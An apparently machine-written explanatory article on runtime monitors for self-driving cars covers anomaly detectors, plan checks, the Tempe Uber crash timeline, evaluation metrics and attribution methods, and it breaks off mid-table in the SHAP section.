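# Anomaly detection and explanation in self-driving cars: can attribution methods flag unsafe model behaviour?

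## What counts as unsafe behaviour in a self-driving car, and what can a monitor see of it?

Software steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving car using data from cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Much of that software consists of neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming with rules. Nobody can list in advance every case in which a trained network will go wrong, so developers can add a second program, called a runtime monitor. It checks the driving model while the car is driving and raises an alarm when the model appears unreliable. The alarm can trigger braking, switch the car to a simpler backup program or request human help.

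Some monitors use attribution methods, which score each part of an input by how much it influenced the model's output. Laid over the camera image, the scores form a heat map called an attribution map, on which the edge of the road or a pedestrian may stand out. People can use the map to understand a decision the model has already made. A more ambitious use is to warn of failures, on the theory that a model about to fail relies on the wrong parts of the scene. Whether that works depends on what the monitor has access to and what it is supposed to catch.

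### How the car decides where to go

Driving systems have two main designs, called multi-module and end-to-end in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024). A multi-module system passes data through four stages. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, prediction forecasts where each object will go, planning picks a safe route among them, and control converts the route into steering and speed commands. A person can read what each stage passes to the next, such as "bicycle, 40 metres ahead, in the left lane".

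An end-to-end planner is a neural network that turns sensor data into a planned path for the car. The simplest related networks output the controls directly. For example, DAVE-2, the NVIDIA network that Grewal and colleagues tested, learned from human driving to predict a steering angle from a front-camera image. Larger networks keep recognisable stages but join them together. According to *AutoDrive-R²* (2025), the 2023 model UniAD was the first to integrate all the sub-tasks this way.

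Both designs have known weaknesses. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) argues that modular systems accumulate errors from stage to stage and scale poorly to rare situations, and that end-to-end networks without language offer no principled way to inspect their reasoning. Between the image and the path, these networks have only a latent representation, the unlabelled intermediate numbers that the network computes.

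Vision-language-action models, a newer family, add written reasoning. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, divides them into single models that do everything and dual systems, in which a slow language model reasons while a fast planner drives. NVIDIA's model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains its driving decisions and predicts a path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how a language model takes in images from several cameras, a text prompt and the car's recent motion, then writes a short passage linking a driving decision to its causes. A second network reads the language model's internal values, layer by layer, and converts random noise in several steps into the acceleration and curvature values that define the path. A monitor on such a car can check the written reasoning as well as the numerical values.

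### Strange is not the same as dangerous

An anomaly is an input, internal state or output unlike those seen in normal driving. A model error is a wrong output, such as labelling a pedestrian as a vehicle. A failure is an outcome, such as a collision or leaving the road, that breaks a stated safety condition. Harm is the injury or damage that may follow. People often use these words interchangeably, but a monitor that is good at catching one can be poor at catching another.

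Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, formally distinguished anomalies from errors. Let f be the model and Ω(x) the true answer for an input x. The model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right, D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, and a perfect monitor raises an alarm on every input outside that set and on no others. An anomaly detector instead raises an alarm on inputs that don't resemble the training data. When the researchers brightened the small photographs in a standard test set by a factor of two, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected every brightened photograph would have rejected about four right answers for each wrong one. The classifier also misread some unaltered photographs, which an anomaly detector would have accepted. In experiments with 27 sets of unusual data and two types of network, the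 researchers found that very good scores at spotting unusual inputs could give a false impression of safety.

That definition suits a classifier, which has one right answer. A planner usually has many acceptable paths, so defining an error also requires deciding how far from ideal is too far.

Both mismatches occur on the road. *Google self-driving car encounters unexpected test scenario* (Thornton, 2016) describes a Google test car in Mountain View, California, meeting a woman in an electric wheelchair who was doing figure eights in the roadway and wielding a broom at a duck. Chris Urmson, who directed the project, said he would never have thought of the scenario. Government Technology's *Google Tests Autonomous Cars for Weird Situations on Surface Streets* quotes him saying the car should conclude that "this is weird. I'm just going to chill out here". The project, now the company Waymo,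 considered the incident a success. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) includes "close encounters of the bird kind" among its examples of how the cars handle rare events. If that account is right, the car drove safely in a highly anomalous scene.

A car can also behave unsafely in an ordinary scene, as Waymo's cars have done around school buses. US traffic has to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but this is so common that a detector of unusual images would be unlikely to flag it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes cars that stopped for such a bus and then set off again while the lights were still flashing. In the incident that led NHTSA to open its investigation in October 2025, a car with no safety operator aboard passed the extended stop arm while students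 were on the other side of the bus. Waymo updated its software, but NHTSA opened a new query in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents had come after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Passing the stop arm is a failure whether or not a child steps out, so a safety record that counts only injuries would miss the cases where no one is hurt.

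Researchers also define "failure" differently. Grewal and colleagues define it as a simulated car leaving its track. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, separates system-level failures, called disengagements, in which a human has to take over, from component-level failures, which are mistakes inside one part, such as a mislabelled patch of an image. A good score on one of these kinds of failure does not imply a good score on the others.

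### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's log and published a timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The first two columns below condense that timeline. The third is an interpretation of which signal a monitor could have read at each point.

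| Seconds before impact | What the driving system computed | Signal open to a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her: "vehicle", not on the car's path | Output: nothing odd yet |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects a new object: "other", standing still | Disagreement between sensors; internal state: no tracking history |
| 4.2 | Lidar: "vehicle", standing still | Disagreement over time: the label has changed again |
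| 3.9 | "Vehicle", travelling along the lane to the left | Output: a forecast that looks normal |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other"; forecast switches too | Disagreement over time, in both label and forecast |
| 2.6 | "Bicycle", standing still | Disagreement over time; internal state: history missing again |
| 2.5 | "Bicycle", travelling along the lane to the left | Output: another normal-looking forecast |
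| 1.5 | "Other", standing still, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it | Output: a sudden change of plan |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; steering around it no longer possible | Output: a predicted collision |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; plan for a gradual slowdown | The system's own alarm |

The changing labels mattered because Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history, the record of its past positions, whenever the object's type changed. The software used the type and this history to predict the object's path, and it treated anything typed "other" as stationary. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that was standing still, or as traffic in the next lane. The design made no allowance for jaywalkers, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

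The input gave a monitor much less evidence of a problem. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by the threat they guard against: operation outside the intended conditions, data unlike the training data, and errors of the model itself. A check on operating conditions would not have raised an alarm in Tempe. The road was dry and lit, the car was within Uber's 45 mph test limit, and Uber allowed testing at night. The system reported no sensor fault. The pedestrian becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, so a monitor for unusual camera images would have given little warning even if it had flagged her.

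A check for disagreement over time is easy to write. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) proposed short functions that look at a model's inputs and outputs and raise an alarm when, for example, an object changes class rapidly or the lidar and camera detections do not overlap. They cited the Tempe investigation as a case involving similar errors. Their functions needed at most 60 lines of code, and in tests on several kinds of data, 88% to 100% of the alarms were correct. Some caught errors the model had made with high confidence, which a monitor of the model's own uncertainty would have missed.

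Such a check is easy to overrate in hindsight, though. A class-change rule works only if the software still records that the "vehicle" and the "other" are the same object. Uber's system kept discarding that link, so the monitor would probably have needed its own tracker. The published timeline also does not show how often labels changed back and forth on uneventful drives. Uber was already concerned about false alarms and had built in a one-second pause before emergency braking because it feared that falsely detected hazards would trigger extreme manoeuvres. In Tempe, the pause ran from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. Even after the pause, the design did not permit hard braking merely to reduce the severity of a crash that braking could not prevent.

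After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and removed the pause. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber told investigators that the new software would have classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before. These are Uber's own figures, and the new version included other changes too. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the human operator, who was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

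Investigators could follow all this because the system was modular. An end-to-end planner might not have produced any labels whose changes they could trace. A monitor on such a planner could still compare successive planned paths, or measure how unusual the image or the latent representation is. It could also compute an attribution map to get some account of what the path depended on.

### Two jobs for an explanation

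An explanation can describe an alarm that something else has raised. Suppose a check for changes in an object's label had raised an alarm in Tempe 4.2 seconds before impact. A message such as "object ahead, label changed twice" would have shown the operator where to look and an engineer what to fix. But the check would have detected the problem, and the alarm would have sounded even if the message were wrong.

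Attribution can also supply the signal that triggers the alarm. The monitor computes an attribution map for every frame, reduces it to a number and raises the alarm when the number is abnormal. ThirdEye, which Grewal and colleagues used as a baseline, turns attention maps, a kind of attribution map, into a score of how suspicious each moment looks. Grewal and colleagues object that such a score is only a proxy for the model's uncertainty and that computing the maps takes a lot of processing time.

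This second claim is much harder to establish, and it is the main question about attribution methods as safety tools. It requires the map to be faithful, meaning that it shows what the model actually relied on, which depends on how the method computes its scores. Even a faithful map helps only if the maps that come before failures differ from the maps of safe driving. The map must also improve enough on simpler signals, such as how much several copies of the model disagree, to justify computing it.

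The Tempe crash illustrates the second of these points. Uber's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the crash, though under changing labels. An attribution map for its object detector might well have highlighted her the whole time. The error was in what the software inferred about her, and a map of which parts of the input influenced a model may look normal during that kind of error.

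### Scoring the alarms

Researchers compare monitors by dividing driving into short windows, recording which windows led to a failure, and counting how many of the failure and non-failure windows each monitor flagged. The numbers below are an invented example with 1,000 windows.

| | Failure followed | No failure followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alarm | 4 | 931 | 935 |
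| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall, the share of failures that the monitor flagged, was 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate, the share of safe moments that it flagged, was 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision, the share of alarms that were right, was 16 of 65, or about 25%. Precision was low despite the low false positive rate because safe moments greatly outnumbered failures, and on real roads the imbalance is far greater.

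All three figures depend on the threshold at which the monitor sounds the alarm, but AUROC does not. It is the chance that a monitor scores a random failure above a random safe case, with ties counting half. A monitor that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. If the monitor in the table gives only two scores, alarm or no alarm, AUROC follows from the counts. There are 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of a failure and a safe case. The failure has the higher score in 16 × 931 = 14,896 of them, and the scores tie in 4,508. AUROC is therefore (14,896 + 4,508/2) / 19,600 = 0.875. A real monitor gives finely graded scores, but the calculation over all the pairs is the same. The 0.875 looks respectable even though most of this monitor's alarms are false.

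Lead time is the time between an alarm and the failure it warns of. The alert in Tempe had a lead time of 0.2 seconds. The lead time needed depends on who has to respond. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. From 44.6 mph, stopping within those limits takes roughly 42 metres, a distance the car covered in a little over two seconds. An alarm during the flickering labels, at any point from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before impact, could have left enough time to stop if braking had begun at once. A person may need far longer. Kuhn cites studies in which drivers took up to 40 seconds to regain control of a car that had been driving itself. Kuhn's own predictor, trained on six months of BMW test drives, flagged over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate below 15%.

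The meaning of such numbers also depends on whether the test is open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the model runs on recorded driving, so its plans don't affect what happens next. If it plans to drift left, the next frame still comes from the car that went straight. Researchers can score the plan by average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took. A smaller error isn't necessarily safer, because a plan 30 centimetres off may clip a cyclist, while one two metres off may be a sensible lane change. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect the input it receives next. Grewal and colleagues used this kind of test. A poor steering angle moves the simulated car towards the edge of the track, which changes the next image the network receives, and the error can grow until the car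 leaves the road. A model's own decisions can cause a failure only in a closed-loop test. Uber's rerun of the Tempe data was closer to an open-loop test. It gave a time at which the new software would have started to brake, but the sensor data came from a car that had not braked.

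## How do anomaly detectors for perception and planning work?

An anomaly detector turns data from the car into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some detectors use only the camera image, while others use the driving model's internal numbers, its planned path or a second sensor. The choice of input largely determines which failures a detector can catch.

### Rebuilding the camera image

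SelfOracle, the monitor that Stocco and Calzana (2019) presented in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reads the image from the front camera. It uses an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. The code is too short to hold every detail, so during training the network learns to keep what ordinary driving images have in common. It then rebuilds a sunny road well and a snowstorm badly. The score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x′:

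d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) Σ (x − x′)²

Here W and H are the image's width and height in pixels, C is the number of colour channels, and the sum runs over every pixel and channel.

SelfOracle needs no examples of failure to set its threshold. The researchers fitted a Gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve that covers only positive numbers, to the errors on normal images. They then chose an acceptable false alarm rate and used the curve to find the error that normal images exceed that often. One of their fits had a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392, which gives an average error of 0.038. On that curve, the threshold is about 0.056 for a false alarm rate of 5% and about 0.065 for 1%. Counting the errors above a threshold would be less reliable because very high errors are rare (Stocco, 2020). If the data contain none above the threshold, the estimated false alarm rate is wrongly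 zero. SelfOracle also averages the errors of several recent frames so that one odd image does not trigger an alarm.

Stocco and Calzana tested the monitor in 72 simulated drives, with three steering networks on three tracks, in normal conditions and in darkness, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted as a success only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. One of the two best autoencoders, set for 5% false alarms, caught 77% of the failures. It flagged 4.6% of the safe windows in normal conditions, but 12% in the altered conditions, where only 28% of its alarms preceded a failure. When set for 1% false alarms, it caught 56% of the failures, and still only 32% of its alarms preceded one.

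The monitor did almost as well six seconds before a failure as it did closer to one. However, the researchers caution that their tracks contained a fairly high level of anomaly throughout. The score may therefore reflect the weather more than an approaching crash.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Reconstruction error counts every pixel equally, whether it belongs to the sky or to a lane marking. An alternative is to use a neural network to compute features of each image and measure how far they lie from those of the training data. Stocco and Calzana built a simple version of this from the published description of an earlier tool, DeepRoad. It ran each image through a standard image classifier, reduced the result to three numbers, and averaged the distances to the 500 closest of 3,000 stored training images. It caught 33% of the failures, fewer than half as many as the autoencoder,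 with a similar rate of false alarms.

Density detectors usually take their features from the driving model itself. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, applied one to LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from seven cameras, and to VAD, an end-to-end planner. They recorded each model's latent representation on training data and compressed it to 128 numbers per frame. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture to these numbers, a set of 32 or 64 overlapping bell-shaped distributions that shows where normal frames cluster. A new frame with numbers z gets the score −log p(z), where p(z) is the mixture's density at z, so the score grows as the frame moves away from the clusters. They set the threshold on a held-out tenth of the training data, choosing the value with the largest gap between recall and false positive rate. This required labelled failures,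 unlike SelfOracle's threshold.

For the lane maps, the better detector reached an AUROC of 0.729 at identifying frames where the predicted lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. The same method was close to chance at identifying planner failures, defined as paths that strayed more than two metres on average from the human driver's or added a collision. Its AUROC was 0.500 with features from the front camera and 0.526 with features from the planner's overhead view of the scene. Apparently, many of the planner's worst paths came in scenes that resembled its training data. The latent representation may still hold signs of failure other than rarity, which a classifier trained on labelled failures could use.

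### Strange inputs and badly trained models

Both kinds of detector measure how unfamiliar the input is, so they can miss the failures of a badly trained model on familiar inputs. Grewal and colleagues ran SelfOracle on drives by deliberately faulty versions of the DAVE-2 steering network, in the same sunny weather as the training images. SelfOracle's recall averaged 57%, compared with 95% in extreme weather. Its autoencoder shares training images with the driving network but has no other connection to it, so replacing the network with one that steers off the road would not change SelfOracle's score for a given image.

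The timing of the detections suggests why the monitor caught even 57%. Recall on the faulty networks was 82% one second before the car left the track, but only 41% three seconds before. A badly steered car eventually gets close to the verge, where the camera's view is unusual, so by then the monitor is mostly detecting the consequences of the fault.

Harmless novelty, such as the wheelchair and the duck in Mountain View, causes the opposite error. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, demonstrated this with a standard control problem in which a small neural network pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The system is safe if the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps. The safety margin is therefore

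ρ = min over the 20 steps of min(12 − |angle|, 2.4 − |position|),

which is positive only if the system stays within both limits throughout. The researchers then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of the altered settings the motion became very unlike the training data, so a density detector would have raised an alarm, yet the margin stayed high. The network had learned to balance poles it had never met.

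### Disagreement among copies of the model

A more direct approach checks whether the driving model's prediction is stable. In a deep ensemble, engineers train several copies of the network on the same data, each starting from different random weights. Every copy processes each image, and the anomaly score is the variance of their predictions, or the average squared distance from their mean. Here is an invented example with five copies that predict a steering angle in degrees.

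| | Five predictions | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm case | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.004 |
| Confused case | −8, 3, 10, −2, 7 | 2.0 | 41.2 |

In the confused case the distances from the mean are −10, 1, 8, −4 and 5. Their squares add up to 206, and dividing by five gives a variance of 41.2. The car would steer two degrees in both cases, so a monitor that read only the final command could not distinguish them, even though their variances differ by a factor of about 10,000.

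Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread of answers from a single network. The software runs the same image through the network many times, switching off a random set of units on each run. This avoids training and storing extra copies, but the network needs dropout layers, and too much dropout makes it drive badly. Grewal and colleagues discarded networks with a dropout rate above 40% because they couldn't complete a lap. For both methods, the researchers set the threshold as SelfOracle does, by fitting a Gamma distribution to scores from normal driving.

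An ensemble of five models took 2.5 milliseconds per image on a desktop processor, and 32 dropout runs took 13.6 milliseconds. However, DAVE-2 is only about 4.7 megabytes, and five copies of a modern planner would put a much greater load on a car's computer.

Disagreement reveals an error only if the copies make different errors. If the training data contained no school buses with flashing lights, all five copies might plan to drive past one, and the variance would be close to zero.

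Evidence from real roads is also weaker than evidence from simulators. Kuhn trained five steering networks on recordings from BMW's test cars and used their variance to predict when a human would have to take over. The AUROC was 0.635, and predictions made seven seconds ahead were no better than chance. A classifier that Kuhn trained on camera images from earlier takeovers reached 0.917. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ensembles, because the five networks were stand-ins for the system driving the car, not copies of it. People also take over for reasons that have little to do with steering, such as another car cutting in.

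### Finding unknown objects in the image

A single score for the whole image does not show where the problem is. Perception systems often include a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The network assigns one of these classes even when the object, such as a mattress, belongs to none of them. Detectors of unknown obstacles therefore add a score for each pixel, which is high when none of the classes fits well. An object-level detector groups neighbouring high-scoring pixels into one object, and may discard groups that lie off the road.

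*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sorts existing methods by what they require. Some retrain the segmentation network, some train an additional network, and some use outlier exposure, which means showing the network examples of foreign objects during training. The paper compares methods on two image sets from the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, one for general anomalies and one for road obstacles, using FPR95 and AUPR. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall.

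Precision matters because normal pixels outnumber anomalous ones, just as safe moments outnumber failures. If an obstacle covers 2,500 of an image's two million pixels, a detector with an FPR95 of 1% finds 2,375 of them but also flags nearly 20,000 normal pixels. Only about 11% of the flagged pixels then belong to the obstacle.

Near-perfect scores can also be misleading. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a pixel-level detector called FCDD to tell damaged roads from clean ones, and it reached an AUROC of about 1.0. But the photographs of clean and damaged roads came from two separate collections, taken with different cameras in different locations. The researchers concluded that the detector had learned to tell the collections apart. It also raised false alarms over lane markings.

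These detectors look for objects that fit no known class. They do not catch a pedestrian whom the network confidently labels as road, or a recognisable child who is about to run into the street. Kuhn addressed the mislabelling by training a separate network on the segmentation network's mistakes to predict whether each pixel's label is wrong. This approach could also predict errors up to half a second ahead by extending the pattern of recent errors. However, engineers need correctly labelled images to find the mistakes used for training.

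### Checking the plan

A monitor can also ignore how the model reached its plan and test the plan itself. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites as an example of a safety envelope, does this with formal rules of motion. Its rule for following another car assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind may still be accelerating during its reaction time, and then brakes less hard. The smallest safe gap is

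d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

where v is the speed of the car behind, u the speed of the car in front, ρ the reaction time, a the acceleration during that time, b the braking of the car behind and B the braking of the car in front. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The gap must then be at least 40 metres. If engineers assume that the car behind can brake at 6 instead of 4, the answer falls to 22 metres. The rule requires no training data, but its threshold is only as good as the assumptions about braking.

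A forecast of the traffic makes rules of this kind more flexible. *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that takes the car's acceleration and steering from the planner's proposed path and estimates those of nearby vehicles from the last two frames. It uses these to predict a box around each vehicle for the next three seconds. The boxes grow over time to allow for errors, up to 130% of actual size for the car itself and 200% for other vehicles. Overlapping boxes mean a possible collision. To reduce false alarms, Argus counts the hazard only if the predicted collision comes no later than the one it predicted a frame earlier, which suggests that the planner isn't steering clear. When enough recent frames contain a hazard, a rule-based driver takes over, and it hands back control after a run of safe plans.

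The researchers tested Argus with three end-to-end planners in closed-loop simulation, where it prevented 64% of safety violations. In one of the two benchmarks, however, Argus had perfect information about its surroundings. A plan check on a real car depends on perception, and it will approve a path through a pedestrian the perception software has missed. In Tempe, a check that relied on Uber's forecasts would have found no collision until the last second or two.

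Forecasts of motion also guide testing better than image novelty does. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, used forecasts to find near misses in simulated drives, then reran those moments with small changes, such as a different model of car nearby. This exposed 38% more failures than guiding the tests with SelfOracle. The method is a tool for engineers rather than a monitor inside a car, but the result suggests that the positions and speeds of other vehicles provide information about collisions that image novelty does not.

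Forecasts can fail in unfamiliar conditions as well. Lin and colleagues therefore put a range around each forecast of the safety margin and adjust its width while the system runs. If δ is the share of misses they are willing to accept, the rule is

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

where eₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the last range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A smaller δₜ gives a wider range. With δ = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, one miss lowers δₜ from 0.10 to 0.055, while a hit raises it only to 0.105. Over a long enough run, the share of misses settles at 10% even if conditions change. The guarantee covers only the average, so it says nothing about any particular moment, and wider ranges bring more false alarms. The method also assumes that the monitor knows the position of every obstacle without error.

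### Comparing the plan with earlier plans

Inconsistency between a planner's successive plans may reveal a problem before the car's motion changes. For example, a car approaching an obstacle can drive straight while its plans swerve left, then right, then left again. Kuhn used this inconsistency as a warning signal on BMW's test cars, which produced ten plans a second, each covering the next three seconds. In one recording, the car repeatedly planned a lane change to the left but never carried it out, and the human driver eventually took over.

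Kuhn trained a classifier on three-second sequences of such plans, taken from 2,624 takeovers and an equal number of uneventful drives. It was correct 79.6% of the time. Half of the test drives ended in a takeover, so precision would be much lower on ordinary roads, where takeovers are rarer. The method needs only the planner's output, so it would work on an end-to-end planner whose internals are inaccessible. It cannot detect a wrong plan that stays steady, as might happen when a car passes a stopped school bus.

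### Asking a language model whether the scene makes sense

Some scenes are dangerous because of what they mean, even though each object in them looks normal. For example, a car may brake on a motorway if it obeys traffic lights that are being carried by a truck. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a monitor in which a language model reasons step by step about which observed objects might confuse the driving system. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), several language models read a description of the scene, label it "Normal" or "Anomaly" and give a confidence score.

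Vision-language models can read the images directly. Runwal and colleagues used Cosmos-Reason1-7B, an NVIDIA model for robotics, as an observer that runs alongside the driving software. It receives five frames covering five seconds, with a prompt to judge whether the scene violates normal driving expectations. The wording of the prompt, rather than a numerical threshold, determines what the model flags, so the false alarm rate is hard to choose in advance.

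Speed is the main obstacle. Without optimisation, the model took about 25 seconds per frame on a powerful desktop graphics card. The researchers cut this to about half a second by storing the model's weights in a four-bit format and using a faster method to compute attention. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 500 metres in 25 seconds and 10 metres in half a second. The researchers argue that half a second is acceptable because anomalies of meaning develop over seconds. That seems fair for a truck carrying traffic lights, but not for a child who steps out between parked cars.

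Compression can also damage the monitor in ways that tests on still images miss. With another four-bit format, NF4, the model's recall on video was 10.6%. On still images, it caught 47% of the anomalies with a precision of 83%, which the researchers considered competitive.

A slow model can instead check the anomalies that a fast detector flags. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a language model to assess whether a flagged anomaly matters. In one simulated drive, the language model classified an anomaly as inconsequential to safety, and the car returned to normal operation. This arrangement directly addresses harmless novelty, but the language model only assesses scenes that the fast detector flags.

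### Several detectors in one car

In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) combined two kinds of detector in a Volkswagen ID.3. One network finds objects in the camera image and another finds them in the lidar data. Their Function Monitor compares the type, distance and size of these objects, and raises an alarm if the differences exceed limits that engineers derived from a hazard analysis. It checks only a safe zone around the car, which changes with speed, steering angle and braking distance. Without this restriction, the sensors' different ranges would cause constant alarms over distant objects.

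The Anomaly Monitor uses autoencoders and related networks to check the camera image for unfamiliar objects and behaviour. The two monitors cover different faults, because camera and lidar outputs can match for an object that neither network has learned to handle and can differ in a scene that looks ordinary.

The design offers several responses to an alarm. If the perception networks disagree, the software can exclude the outlier and combine the other results. If the scene is unfamiliar, the car can switch to a simpler system with no neural networks, which clusters lidar points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. It can also make an emergency stop. When the car cannot resolve the problem, a remote operator can change its driving mode, stop it or steer it. Every alarm also starts a recording for later training, which helps select the data to keep, since the sensors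 produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre.

The researchers tested the monitors in a parking lot. In one test, they placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera network labelled it a truck, the lidar network found no vehicle, and the Function Monitor triggered an emergency stop. With only two networks there was no majority, so the monitor could detect the disagreement but not identify which network was right. Stopping was sensible in a parking lot, but it could be dangerous on a motorway.

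In the other test, a person lay in the car's path. The perception network had been trained on pedestrians, but not on ones lying down. The Anomaly Monitor raised an alarm and the car stopped. The researchers then retrained the network on the recording and repeated the test. The network recognised the pedestrian and the monitor raised no alarm, as intended. The person was in as much danger as before, but the driving system was again responsible for stopping.

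The researchers demonstrated each monitor on its own, without measuring recall or false alarm rates, and had not yet tested the switch to the simpler perception system.

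## How do attribution methods work, and do they show what a driving model relied on?

Unlike most anomaly detectors, an attribution method needs no record of normal driving, because its scores depend only on how the trained model responds to one input. Some of the main methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, others hide parts of the image and record how the output changes, and others divide the output among parts of the image using a rule for sharing credit. These methods can give different results for the same image, and an attribution map that looks sensible to a person may still be wrong about what the model relied on.

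### Gradients

Let F(x) be one number that the model computes from image x, such as a steering angle. The gradient method scores pixel i by

Mᵢ = |∂F/∂xᵢ|

which is how fast F changes when that pixel changes very slightly. Engineers train networks with the same kind of derivative, so one pass forward through the network and one pass back gives the scores for every pixel.

Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved in small steps between two images that look identical to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply. Their remedy is to average the maps of n noisy copies of the image:

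M(x) averaged = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. But the researchers judged the maps by eye, and they acknowledged that the speckle might reflect what the network really does, in which case smoothing would hide it.

Gradients also miss features that have already had their full effect. Suppose a planner brakes as hard as it can for any obstacle within 20 metres. If an obstacle is 10 metres away, tiny changes to its pixels don't affect the braking, so their gradients are close to zero even though the obstacle is the only reason for braking. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging each pixel's gradient along a straight line from a blank baseline image x′ to the real image x, then multiplying by the pixel's difference from the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), where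 F is the model's output. However, a pixel equal to the baseline always scores zero, so a perfectly black car is missing from the map if the baseline is black.

Grad-CAM uses feature maps instead of pixels. These are coarse grids in which a late layer of the network records where it has found some pattern. If Aᵏ is the grid for pattern k and Z is the number of cells, then

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂F/∂Aᵏ, summed over the cells

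M = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ), summed over the patterns

The weight αₖ measures how strongly pattern k increases the output. For the 224-pixel-wide images that classifiers usually take, the grid may have only 7 × 7 cells. Each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, which could include both a distant pedestrian and a parked car beside them.

### Hiding parts of the image

Masking methods need no access to the network's internals. Occlusion slides a grey square across the image and records how far the output falls at each position. RISE hides many random regions at once, and repeats this thousands of times:

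Mᵢ = (1 / Np) Σ F(masked image j) × mⱼᵢ

Here N is the number of masks, p is the average share of the image left visible, and mⱼᵢ is 1 if mask j leaves pixel i visible and 0 if not. The score is therefore roughly the average output over the runs in which the pixel was visible.

All those runs take time. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, timed 13 methods on small photographs using one graphics card. SmoothGrad took 21 milliseconds per image, Grad-CAM 27 milliseconds, RISE 0.67 seconds and occlusion 11 seconds. A car moving at 20 metres per second would travel about half a metre during Grad-CAM's calculation and 13 metres during RISE's.

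### Sharing the credit: SHAP and LIME

Hiding one region at a time gives misleading scores when the model's output depends on a combination of regions. For example, a hypothetical planner might brake for a lead vehicle, and brake harder if a lane marking shows that the vehicle is in the car's own lane.

| Visible to the planner | Braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Lane marking only | 0.4 |
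| Lead vehicle only | 2.0 |
| Both | 4.0 |

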